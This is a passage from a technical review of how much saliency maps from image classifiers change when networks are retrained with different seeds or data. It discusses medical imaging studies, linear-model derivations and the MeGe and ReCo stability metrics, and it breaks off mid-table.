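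The last exchange matters most, and Elangovan and Ting are right about it. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are different functions of the same network, so one can be stable while the other is not. This would be true even if their experiment had found no reversal. But the argument applies equally to the score. InceptionV3 ranks first by IoU and last by Pearson correlation, so "stable under LayerCAM" is still incomplete. A complete claim would also name the score, the threshold, the rescaling and the chance level.

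They make four proposals. Journals and conferences should require stability results from at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. Regulators should have manufacturers name the attribution method and validate again if they change it. Developers choosing between equally accurate networks should prefer the one whose stability varies least between methods. In their results this is DenseNet201, with scores of 0.699 and 0.690. Benchmarks should penalise networks whose stability depends on the method, by subtracting the variance across methods from the average score. That penalty would be very small in their own results, where the largest variance is below 0.005.

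A more basic limit of the experiment as a test of stability is that fine-tuning is supposed to change the network. At epoch 8 the convolutional layers still had the weights they had learned from everyday photographs, and by epoch 19 they had trained on X-rays for nine epochs. A faithful map should reflect that change. InceptionV3's performance changed the most. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. Yet InceptionV3 has the highest IoU under LayerCAM. That could mean that it learned to use the same areas of the image better, or that large masks overlap regardless of what the network has learned. Separating unwanted variation from learning requires comparing networks that have finished the same training on the same data and differ only in the random seed.

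## How much do saliency maps change when the same model is trained again on the same data?

To measure seed variance directly, Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks for each setting in their main comparison. In the best-documented setting, they trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes such as churches, golf balls and springer spaniels. The 30 networks differed only in their initial weights and batch order. All had validation accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent, so there was little reason to prefer one over another on accuracy.

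### Thirty trainings of one network

For each validation image, Woerl and colleagues computed the signal-to-noise ratio $\lVert \mu \rVert / \lVert \sigma \rVert$ of the 30 maps, then averaged the ratios over all the images. At a ratio of 1, the pattern common to all the networks is as large as the typical deviation from it.

The table shows Woerl and colleagues' results for three architectures and two datasets. CIFAR10 is a set of very small photographs also in ten classes. DeepLIFT is an attribution method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline image and passes the differences back to the pixels. They applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients, and computed Grad-CAM at the last layer (top) and at an earlier one. To save computing time, they used a tenth of the validation images for Integrated Gradients, and 50 images for SmoothGrad and LIME.

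| Method | CIFAR10: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Imagenette: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM (top) | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |
| Grad-CAM (intermediate) | 0.612 | 1.112 | 0.680 | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
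| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| LIME | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |

For input gradients from ResNet18 on Imagenette, the variation across training runs is 1.7 times as large as the mean map. If $R$ is the size of the mean map divided by the size of the variation, two networks' maps of the same image have a cosine similarity of about $R^2/(1+R^2)$. This formula gives 0.26 for input gradients, 0.13 for SHAP and 0.85 for top-layer Grad-CAM.

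The ratio differed between classes but did not correlate with prediction quality. A confident, correct prediction therefore does not indicate that the saliency map would stay similar if the model were retrained.

A low ratio could reflect only fine speckle, so Woerl and colleagues also looked at the maps. For one photograph of a golf ball, the area marked by a single network had almost no overlap with the area marked in the mean map. They picked such examples by hand for their variability, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

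SHAP has the lowest ratio in all six columns, despite its strong theoretical justification. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method which responds closely to the features a network uses might also show the influence of the initial weights more clearly, so they don't take the low ratio as evidence that SHAP is a bad method. Some of the variation in LIME and SHAP may also come from their own random draws, which the experiment did not separate from the effect of training.

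### Where the variation comes from

Woerl and colleagues trained another set of ResNet18 networks that all started from the same weights, to separate the effects of initial weights and batch order. The ratio for input gradients rose from 0.694 to 0.830, but the maps still marked different places.

We can use these two figures to estimate how much the initial weights contribute. Set the squared size of the overall mean map to 1, and write $V_w$ for the variance due to the initial weights and $V_o$ for the variance due to batch order. When all the networks share their initial weights, any pattern that those weights produce every time becomes part of the mean map, so $V_w$ moves from the noise to the signal:

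$$V_w + V_o = \frac{1}{0.694^2} = 2.08, \qquad \frac{1 + V_w}{V_o} = 0.830^2 = 0.69$$

The solution is $V_w \approx 0.25$ and $V_o \approx 1.82$, so the initial weights account for about 12 per cent of the seed variance in this experiment. This estimate is rough because it treats average ratios as if they came from a single image. But even if the mean map were equally strong in both cases, the share would be only 30 per cent, so most of the variance came from the order of the batches.

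Other training details matter about as much. When Woerl and colleagues replaced their fast training schedule with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the ratio was 0.79. Switching from batch normalisation to instance normalisation, two ways of keeping activations in a stable range, hardly changed the ratio (0.694 against 0.702).

The architecture has a larger effect. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, they trained 20 networks for every combination of depth (one to four convolutional layers) and width (4 to 128 filters), with and without nonlinear parts. Wider networks had steadier gradients, and the ratio grew roughly as the square root of the width. They attribute this to averaging, since a wide network has many parallel paths from the pixels to the output. Each added layer lowered the ratio. Adding ReLU or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood,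 lowered it sharply.

The networks with a convex training problem, meaning one with no separate local minima where different runs could end up, were by far the steadiest. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed found a similar contrast with another measure. They trained the same model twice, computed maps from each version, and trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to tell which version a map came from. If the classifier's accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the pair is $1 - 2|M - 0.5|$, which is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. For SHAP maps of handwritten digits, support vector machines, whose training is convex, had a consistency of 0.94, compared with 0.07 for a small convolutional network and 0 for ResNet18.

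These consistency scores can understate how similar the maps are. A score of 0 means that each network's maps can be told apart from the others', but the only difference could be a faint one in a few pixels. The scores can also overstate similarity. If two networks produced the same range of maps but assigned them to different images, logistic regression could do no better than chance at telling the networks apart, and the consistency would be 1.

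### Does Grad-CAM's lead come from its low resolution?

Top-layer Grad-CAM is the only method in the table that mostly scores above 1, and Woerl and colleagues recommend it to anyone who cannot train many networks. Its maps are also by far the coarsest. On an image 128 pixels wide, the last layer's grid is 4 × 4 in a ResNet and 8 × 8 in VGG19, and the two ResNets have higher ratios than VGG19 on Imagenette. CIFAR10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so unless one enlarges them first, the last grid in a standard ResNet has a single cell, and the Grad-CAM map is one brightness value with no spatial pattern.

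Grad-CAM's ratio is also raised by its final ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Applied to standard normal noise, the ReLU gives a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so pure noise has a ratio of about 0.68 however many networks we train. Without the ReLU, the ratio for noise is 0.19 with thirty maps. Intermediate Grad-CAM scores 0.61 and 0.75 on VGG19, close to the ratio for noise alone. The input gradients have lower ratios, but they keep their signs and are well above their own noise level.

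Top-layer Grad-CAM has ratios between 1.37 and 3.17 on Imagenette, far more than the ReLU can explain, so the networks share a pattern there. We can't tell from the table how much of Grad-CAM's lead would remain at equal resolution. Moving to the earlier layer halves the ratio for ResNet18, from 2.36 to 1.17, but it changes both the grid size and the features that Grad-CAM combines. A fair comparison would average every method's map over the same 4 × 4 cells before computing the ratio.

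### Averaging the maps of retrained networks

The gain from averaging maps, as Woerl and colleagues propose, is easy to predict. If the trainings are independent, the variance of the mean of $n$ maps is $\sigma_i^2/n$ at each pixel, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of $n$:

$$R_n = \sqrt{n} \, R_1$$

Thirty networks raise the ratio 5.5-fold, and fifty raise it 7-fold. Doubling the ratio always takes four times as many networks. Reaching a ratio of 3 with ResNet18 on Imagenette would take about 26 networks for input gradients, 60 for SHAP and 2 for top-layer Grad-CAM. Woerl and colleagues ran all their experiments on one desktop computer with a single graphics card, so the computation is manageable for small networks and datasets, but it grows quickly for large ones.

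Combining a few networks does not make saliency maps much more consistent. Watson and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNet-121 networks to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. The SHAP maps had a consistency of 0.333 for single networks and 0.337 for ensembles of three.

The mean map can also mislead. Suppose half of the invented hospital's networks rely on the lower right lung and the other half on the edge of the heart. The mean map then shows both areas at half strength, although no network uses both. A map of the per-pixel variance would reveal the split, so it makes sense to publish both maps.

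If the hospital deploys the whole ensemble and uses its average score, the mismatch disappears for input gradients, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, because all three are linear in the network's output. It remains for Grad-CAM, which discards negative values separately in each network.

Woerl and colleagues have some evidence that a single network learns only part of what defines a class. They generated images that maximise a class's score, using either one ResNet18 or an ensemble of 20. The ensemble's images were often cleaner and seemed to show more complete features of the class. They got a similar impression from viewing the saliency maps of many networks in sequence, where some of the variation looked like background noise and some like a shift from one feature of the object to another.

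### Brain scans and eye photographs

Medical datasets are much smaller than Imagenette. Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, used 969 brain scans from 344 people, 193 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. They set aside 96 people for validation and testing and trained the same three-dimensional network ten times on scans from the other 248, with new initial weights and a new batch order each time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on patients and on healthy people, ranged from 83 to 90 per cent.

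Eitel and Ritter averaged each network's maps over all correctly recognised patients, and the averages still differed visibly across the ten networks. With Guided Backprop, some averages highlighted the hippocampus, a memory structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, while others did not. To measure the differences, they added up the scores within each region of a brain atlas, listed the ten highest-scoring regions for each network, and computed what share of the list two networks had in common. They compared four methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer, and occlusion, which blanks out one patch at a time and records the drop in the score.

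| Method | Total score per region | Score relative to region size | Patients relative to healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| Guided Backprop | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |

Region size inflates the figures near 97 per cent. Large regions, such as the white matter and the cerebellum, collect the most score because of their size, and a map with the same value everywhere would reach 100 per cent in the first column. Agreement falls once region size no longer affects the ranking. It falls further when the ranking depends on the difference between patients and healthy people, which is what matters to a researcher looking for signs of the disease. Guided Backprop does well here, but it is also the method whose maps barely changed when all the weights were random.

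Occlusion is relevant to the question about Grad-CAM because it shows that coarse maps are not necessarily stable. Occlusion maps are by far the coarsest of the four, yet LRP maps are more stable in every column when both methods use the same atlas regions.

Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, tested whether the regions important to one network also matter to another. They also studied Alzheimer's disease, using maps of grey matter, which shrinks as the disease advances. For each trained network, they searched for the smallest smooth mask that would make the network classify a whole group of patients as healthy when the grey matter in the masked areas was made to look restored.

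One study compared five networks trained on the same data and five trained on different but overlapping subsets of the data (folds). Over 120 brain regions, the masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between runs on the same data and 0.65 between folds. Masks made for individual patients with a single network had a similarity of 0.80 between patients, so retraining the network changed the marked regions more than switching to another patient did. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the individual masks used much stronger smoothing and size penalties.

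The search for masks did not cause the variation. When Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues kept the same network and repeated the search on patients from a different study, the two masks had similarities between 0.89 and 0.99.

The clearest result came from the functional test. When scans were covered with a mask made for one network and shown to another network trained on the same data, the second network was largely unaffected and still gave Alzheimer's disease an average probability of 0.82. This is hard to explain by noise in the maps alone and suggests that the networks relied on partly different regions. Each mask may instead exploit a weakness specific to its own network, since the search rewards anything that changes the output. The masks did overlap in places that make medical sense. Across the folds, all five had a hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus among their five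 strongest regions.

The model for each fold also started from different initial weights, so the small gap between 0.65 and 0.69 suggests that the choice of training patients added little to the variance from the seed. But this is a weak test of sampling variance, because any two training sets in a five-fold split share three quarters of their patients.

Two other medical studies point the same way but provide weaker evidence. In *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, Shi, Wang and colleagues trained a network from ten random seeds on brain scans of 166 people with Alzheimer's disease and 512 healthy people. None of the six attribution methods they tested, including Grad-CAM, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.5. However, they sorted each map's scores from highest to lowest and compared scores of the same rank, regardless of their location in the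 brain. A low correlation therefore shows that the scores are distributed differently from map to map, but not that the bright areas moved. The networks were also weak, with an accuracy of 75 per cent, when labelling everyone in the dataset healthy would be right 76 per cent of the time.

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, studied glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. They trained four architectures on five folds of 591 images, starting each time from ImageNet weights. For each of 148 test images, they kept the pixels that scored at least 75 per cent of the map's maximum and recorded the share that fell into each of six sectors of the optic disc and the background. They then computed the Spearman correlation between folds over all these shares.

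The median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. Sigut and colleagues also compared each trained network with a copy with random weights, and found correlations of up to about 0.25 in absolute value. So for VGG19 and InceptionV3, two trained networks typically agreed no better than a trained network and a random one sometimes did, even though the comparison used only seven areas per image. Because the folds contain different images, the correlations between trained networks reflect both seed variance and sampling variance.

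In *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) reviewed 75 studies that used interpretable networks on brain images and found that 62 had not tested robustness at all. For the effect of different initial weights, they cite only the two Alzheimer's studies by Eitel and Ritter and by Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, both of which found marked differences. Munroe and colleagues advise averaging maps over several runs and folds.

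### Pretrained networks and vision transformers

Developers of medical classifiers often start from a network already trained on other images. Whether this makes the saliency maps more stable seems to depend on how much of the network they retrain. The chest X-ray networks of Watson and colleagues started from pretrained weights and used a dataset of 77,483 images, far more than in the brain and eye studies. Even so, their SHAP consistency was 0.333, which means that logistic regression could tell the maps from two trainings apart about 83 per cent of the time. Consistency was lower still for Integrated Gradients, at 0.17.

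In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, by contrast, Re Depaolini and Hasson froze the pretrained networks completely and trained only a small set of final layers to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. The maps were mostly stable over ten trainings, particularly for EfficientNetB3 and a self-supervised network called Barlow Twins, as expected when the frozen layers, which extract all the visual features, are identical every time. Maps from different architectures, whose frozen layers extract different features, still agreed only weakly, even when the architectures predicted the ratings about equally well.

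Woerl and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. These networks cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, which they update layer by layer. Patch decoding, a popular way to get a saliency map from a vision transformer, applies the network's final classification step to every patch token and takes the score for the class as the patch's importance. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, found that this method can give the background higher scores than the object.

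The training procedure makes a large difference. Several ordinary versions of the transformer ViT-B/16 gave the object the higher average score in at least 98 per cent of images. A version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that tolerate small changes, did so in only 6.4 per cent. In controlled experiments on synthetic data, the task and the data made a normal or an inverted map more likely, but did not determine which one a given training run produced. Schaffer and colleagues also prove, for a very small transformer and a simple task, that infinitely many settings of the weights implement the best possible classification rule, some of which give normal maps and others inverted ones.

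Patch decoding is more fragile than the methods in the table above, because training usually applies the final step only to a separate summary token, not to the patches. An inverted map is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the background, but it does show how much a map can change between networks that classify equally well.

### Single maps and summaries over many images

Some researchers want to know what a classifier relies on in general, and can pool its maps over many images. Pooling removes part of the seed variance. For one region of the image, write network $k$'s score on image $i$ as

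$$S_i^{(k)} = c_i + a_k + e_{ik}$$

where $c_i$ is common to all the networks, $a_k$ is a tendency of network $k$ to score the region higher or lower on every image, and $e_{ik}$ is what remains. If these parts are independent, the seed variance is $\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(e)$ for a single image and $\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(e)/N$ for the average over $N$ images. Pooling over more patients shrinks only the second term.

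Pooling maps across images works well for OSCAR, a method that Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) present in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They divide every map into blocks, rank the blocks within each image by average score, and take each block's median rank over the test set to get one profile per network. To test whether a hair-colour classifier uses gender as a shortcut, they correlate its profile with that of a gender classifier, controlling for the profile of a third network, a hair-colour classifier trained on more balanced data. On photographs of faces, with Grad-CAM maps, this correlation stayed nearly the same when they retrained all three networks from different seeds. They attribute this stability to the blocks, which smooth out pixel noise, and the ranks, which remove differences in scale.

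Pooling does not always remove the differences between trainings. In the brain studies, Eitel and Ritter averaged over all correctly recognised patients, and Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues fitted each mask to a whole group, but both still found large differences. In the formula, this means that $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ was large. Watson and colleagues could recognise a network from its maps with logistic regression for the same reason, since the regression can only use differences that recur from image to image.

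The face experiment made it easy for the networks to agree. Achara and colleagues deliberately built the shortcut into the training data, where 9,950 of the 10,000 images showed either a blond woman or a man who was not blond. Every network could use the same strong cue, in roughly the same place in every picture. A set of a few hundred brain scans contains several weaker cues, and networks trained separately can rely on different ones. Munroe and colleagues do cite three brain-imaging studies that found group-level maps to be stable even between datasets, but the maps in the example they describe had a correlation of only 0.59.

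## What happens to saliency maps when training images are few?

Most of the retraining experiments described so far kept the training images fixed, so they measured only seed variance. Measuring sampling variance as well requires several training sets, with models trained on each set using several seeds.

Suppose an engineer draws $A$ training sets and trains $B$ networks on each, with different seeds. For one pixel, let $v_a$ be the variance of its score across the seeds on training set $a$, and $\bar S_a$ its average score there. The two parts of the explanation variance are then roughly

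$$\hat V_{\text{seed}} = \frac{1}{A} \sum_{a=1}^{A} v_a, \qquad \hat V_{\text{sampling}} = \mathrm{Var}_a(\bar S_a) - \frac{\hat V_{\text{seed}}}{B}$$

The subtraction is needed because the variance of an average over $B$ seeds still includes $1/B$ of the seed variance. With ten seeds, a seed variance of 4 and no sampling variance, the averages would still have a variance of 0.4 across training sets.

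Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, split the variance of predictions into a part due to the random seed and a part due to the sampling of training data. They trained 100 networks for each width, using ten seeds for each of the two averages. The networks had a single hidden layer and classified small photographs or house numbers. Once the networks were large enough to fit the data easily, seed variance fell as they grew wider, while sampling variance levelled off and became the larger part. Woerl and colleagues also found steadier saliency maps in wider networks, but they changed only the seed. If maps behave like predictions, a wide network could do well in a test that retrains it with new seeds and still depend heavily on which patients the hospital happened to have.

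Neal and colleagues remark that a smaller dataset can only increase variance. In a linear model, this is true of the seed variance of saliency maps, but whether it is true of their sampling variance depends on the measure.

### A linear model with more pixels than images

Take the model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with one weight for each of $p$ pixels. Its input gradient, with the signs kept, is $w$ itself, so the explanation variance is the variance of $w$. Let the $n$ training images be the rows of a matrix $X$, with labels $y$, and let $n < p$. Gradient descent on the squared error starts from random weights $w_0$ and repeats the step

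$$w \leftarrow w - \eta X^\top (Xw - y)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Whatever the errors $Xw - y$ are, the change in $w$ is a weighted sum of training images. Any part of $w_0$ at right angles to all the training images therefore never changes. The fit to the labels fixes everything else. If no training image is a combination of the others, training ends at

$$w = \underbrace{(I - X^+X)\, w_0}_{\text{never touched by the data}} + \underbrace{X^+ y}_{\text{learned}}, \qquad X^+ = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1}$$

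Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) give this result in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* and point out that these weights are closer to the starting point than any others that fit the data perfectly.

When training images are few, a saliency map can depend on the weights the model started with. Consider a linear model with two pixels, one in the lung and one at the edge of the heart. Its only training image has the label 1, and both pixels have the value 1, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Training from $(0.8, 0)$ ends at $(0.9, 0.1)$, and the saliency map highlights the lung. Training from $(0, 0.8)$ ends at $(0.1, 0.9)$, and the map highlights the heart. Each map describes its own model exactly, and the two models do differ. If the lung pixel is 1 and the heart pixel is 0, the first model gives a score of 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The models agree on any image where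 the two pixels are equal.

If the initial weights are independent with variance $\tau^2$, their total variance is $\tau^2 p$ before training and $\tau^2 (p - n)$ afterwards. A share of $(p-n)/p$ of the initial randomness therefore survives in the map, and with realistic images this share is close to 1.

Sampling variance comes from the learned part, $X^+y$. Suppose that some true weights $w^*$ produce the labels without error, and that pixel values are independent with equal variance. The learned part is then the portion of $w^*$ that lies within the span of the training images, which is a random $n$-dimensional slice of a $p$-dimensional space. Averaged over training sets, it equals $(n/p)\,w^*$, and its total variance is

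$$\frac{n}{p}\left(1 - \frac{n}{p}\right) \lVert w^* \rVert^2$$

The trace of the covariance matrix increases with $n$ until $n$ reaches half of $p$. Fifty images give a very faint learned map, and faint maps can't differ much, so by this measure maps learned from 50 images would be steadier than maps learned from 1,000. Dividing the trace by the squared size of the mean map corrects for the faintness and gives $(p-n)/n$, which falls as images are added. Equivalently, the learned maps from two independent training sets have an expected cosine similarity of about $n/p$.

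| Training images | Initial randomness left in the map | Similarity of learned maps from two training sets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 200 | 99.6% | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 98.0% | 0.020 |
| 25,000 | 50.2% | 0.498 |

These figures are for greyscale images of 224 × 224 pixels, so $p = 50{,}176$. *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging* gives a bound in which explanation variance is at most a constant times $VC(\mathcal{F})/n$. For linear classifiers $VC(\mathcal{F})$ is about $p$, so the bound falls twenty-fold between 50 and 1,000 images, while the seed variance in this model falls by less than 2 per cent. The bound can still hold with a suitable constant, but we can learn little from it about how fast maps become steadier.

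Setting $w_0 = 0$ removes all the seed variance. In the two-pixel example, every training run then ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$. The result is perfectly repeatable, but the single training image contains no more information about the lung and the heart than before. A zero in such a map may mean that the pixel is irrelevant or that the training images never tested it. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, gradually has the same effect on the part of the weights that the training images leave untouched. Neither method reduces sampling variance as adding new patients would.

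### What carries over to real images and deep networks

Pixels in real X-rays are not independent, since neighbouring pixels have similar values. Chests also look much alike, so a modest number of images can cover most of the ways in which they differ. The table's similarity column is therefore too pessimistic. The column for initial randomness still holds, because it depends only on $n$ and $p$. However, the randomness that remains in the map is mostly fine speckle, because training on smooth images leaves fine patterns in the weights almost unchanged. Blurring the map would remove much of this speckle. Predictions can also be far more stable than maps, because the randomness left in the weights affects the score only through features of a new image that no combination of training images reproduces.

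The linear model also leaves out the effect of batch order, which was the largest source of seed variance in Woerl and colleagues' ResNet18 experiment. A linear model trained until its error is zero reaches the same solution whatever the order of the images. A deep network has many separate solutions, and the order helps determine which one it reaches.

Part of the argument does extend to nonlinear models. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that, under conditions on how the outputs respond to the weights near the starting point, gradient descent fits the training data perfectly and ends not much farther from its start than the nearest perfect solution. They apply this to shallow networks, among other models. For extremely wide networks there is an even closer parallel. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) writes the trained network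 as

$$f(x) = g(x) + \Theta(x, X)\, \Theta(X, X)^{-1} \big(y - g(X)\big)$$

where $g$ is the network before training, and the kernel $\Theta$ measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. Taking the gradient of both sides with respect to $x$ gives the saliency map of the untrained network plus a correction assembled from $n$ training images. With few images, the correction has few ingredients with which to cancel the initial map.

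This formula assumes that the network's internal features barely change during training. Ordinary networks do change their features, so the 99.9 per cent is not a forecast for a ResNet. The reason for the instability still applies to them, though, because the training images leave part of the map undetermined and something other than those images has to determine it.

When a network is pretrained, the part of its saliency map that the new training images leave unchanged comes from the earlier training, for example on everyday photographs. *Representation Transfer Learning via Multiple Pre-trained models for Linear Regression* (2023) shows that gradient descent from pretrained linear weights ends at those weights plus a combination of the new training examples. In the formula above, $w_0$ is then the same in every run, so seed variance disappears, just as it does when training starts from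 zero. The unchanged part of the map may reflect useful knowledge about edges and textures, but it is not evidence about pneumonia, even if it appears in all ten retrained networks.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* fits this account. The maps from its frozen networks were mostly stable even though each of the ten versions was trained on a different random 70 per cent of 1,367 images. Evidently, fewer than a thousand labels can be enough for repeatable maps if all the visual features were learned from other data.

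### Leaving images out: MeGe and ReCo

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, proposed two measures that involve retraining the model on changed training data. They reasoned that a good explanation of an image should stay about the same when that image is removed from the training set. Retraining once per image would take too long, so they removed images in groups.

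They divide the data into $k$ equal folds and train $k$ networks, each on all the folds but one. In their experiments $k$ is 5, and the five networks have similar accuracy. For an image $x$ in fold $i$, network $i$ has never seen $x$, while the other four have trained on it. They compute the map of $x$ from network $i$ and compare it with the map from each other network $j$, using the distance

$$\delta = 1 - |\rho|$$

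where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. If both networks classify $x$ correctly, the distance goes into a set $S^{=}$. If exactly one of them does, it goes into a set $S^{\neq}$. They discard the distance if both are wrong.

**MeGe**, short for mean generalizability, turns the average distance in $S^{=}$ into a similarity:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean of } S^{=}}$$

**ReCo**, or relative consistency, asks whether maps differ more when the predictions differ. For a threshold $\gamma$, let $P(\gamma)$ be the share of distances up to $\gamma$ that come from $S^{=}$, and $Q(\gamma)$ the share of distances above $\gamma$ that come from $S^{\neq}$. Then

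$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_\gamma \; P(\gamma) + Q(\gamma) - 1$$

Suppose $S^{=}$ contains the distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and $S^{\neq}$ contains 0.5 and 0.8. The mean of $S^{=}$ is 0.37, so MeGe is 0.73. ReCo is highest at a threshold of 0.6. Three of the four distances up to 0.6 come from $S^{=}$, so the first term is 0.75. The second term depends on a single distance, 0.8, and is 1 because that distance comes from $S^{\neq}$. ReCo is therefore $0.75 + 1 - 1 = 0.75$.

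Fel and colleagues checked the measures by damaging the networks, either adding noise to 5, 10 or 30 per cent of the layers or training with the same percentages of wrong labels. Both scores fell as the damage grew, while a common measure of faithfulness hardly changed. They call this test necessary but not sufficient. Adding separate noise to each network should lower any measure of agreement, so the test with wrong labels is more informative.

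Because the distance $1 - |\rho|$ uses an absolute value, a map and its exact inverse have a distance of zero. Two networks would therefore count as being in perfect agreement under MeGe if one marked the lung and the other marked everything except the lung. The distance also never exceeds 1, so MeGe should never fall below 0.5, yet the paper reports 0.45 for input gradients on CIFAR10 and 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet. The experiments must have used some other distance or scaling, which makes the scores hard to interpret in absolute terms.

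MeGe has a larger problem as a measure of sampling variance, because with five folds any two networks share three quarters of their training images. In the linear model with independent pixels and few images, trained from zero weights, maps from two such training sets would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with 0.001 for two separate sets of 50 images. The squared distance between the maps would be only a quarter of what it would be with entirely new patients. MeGe also doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the seed, since its definition treats training as deterministic. None of the datasets in the experiments was small; CIFAR10, for example, has 60,000 images.

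The paper's most striking result concerns **1-Lipschitz networks**, whose output can change by no more than the image does, $|f(x_1) - f(x_2)| \leq \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$. This caps the length of the input gradient at 1. On CIFAR10, ReCo compares as follows.

| Method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
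| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |

MeGe also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++. The networks had comparable accuracies, at about 78 per cent, but they differed in architecture as well as in the constraint. The 1-Lipschitz network has three convolutional layers and average pooling, whereas ResNet-18 has 18 layers, and Woerl and colleagues found that extra depth alone makes gradients less steady. Testing the same shallow network without the constraint would have shown how much the constraint contributed. The constraint remains a promising idea for small datasets, but the paper doesn't test it on them.

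Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, is a related remedy. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) compared two networks trained from different seeds, with 10 per cent of the training images exchanged for test images. Their saliency maps were considerably more alike after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The experiment changed the seed and the sample together, so it does not separate their effects, and it replaced only a small share of the images.

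Using separate training sets gives a stricter test. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each pair of maps. The average overlap (IoU) was 0.061 for input gradients, 0.085 for Integrated Gradients and 0.110 for Grad-CAM. These values are well above the roughly 0.005 expected by chance, but most of the top pixels still differed, even with half a million training images per network. Grad-CAM's SSIM for the same pairs was 0.872, so whether the maps look stable again depends on the measure.

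The comparison includes no pair of networks that differ only in the seed, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the different photographs. Two published versions of ResNet50, trained with different recipes, had an overlap of 0.050 for input gradients, slightly less than the pair trained on separate photographs. SmoothGrad, which adds noise and averages, doubled the overlap for the pair trained on separate photographs to 0.122. Ye and Farnia also prove a bound for retraining on changed data, which becomes tighter as the training set grows.

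### Pneumonia X-rays with 50 to 1,000 training images

In *Hallucinating Health*, Sharma, Kafle and colleagues (2026) studied the case most like that of the invented hospital. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays of children aged one to five, using 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 images. They trained a second set of networks on randomly rotated and mirrored copies, a technique called data augmentation. All the networks started from ImageNet weights and trained for 32 epochs.

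They worry about what they call hallucinated explanations, which are maps that highlight something unrelated to the disease, such as the border of the image, while the network is more than 95 per cent confident. To detect such maps, they masked the highest-scoring pixels step by step and measured how the network's confidence fell. A positive score on this test means that masking those pixels lowered the confidence, as it should if the map is faithful.

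| Training images | Confidence | Grad-CAM | Confidence, augmented | Grad-CAM, augmented | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9922 | 0.0064 | 0.9962 | 0.0013 | −0.0029 |
| 100 | 0.9976 | 0.0269 | 0.9985 | 0.0001 | −0.0021 |
| 200 | 0.9991 | 0.0028 | 0.9991 | −0.0001 | −0.0009 |
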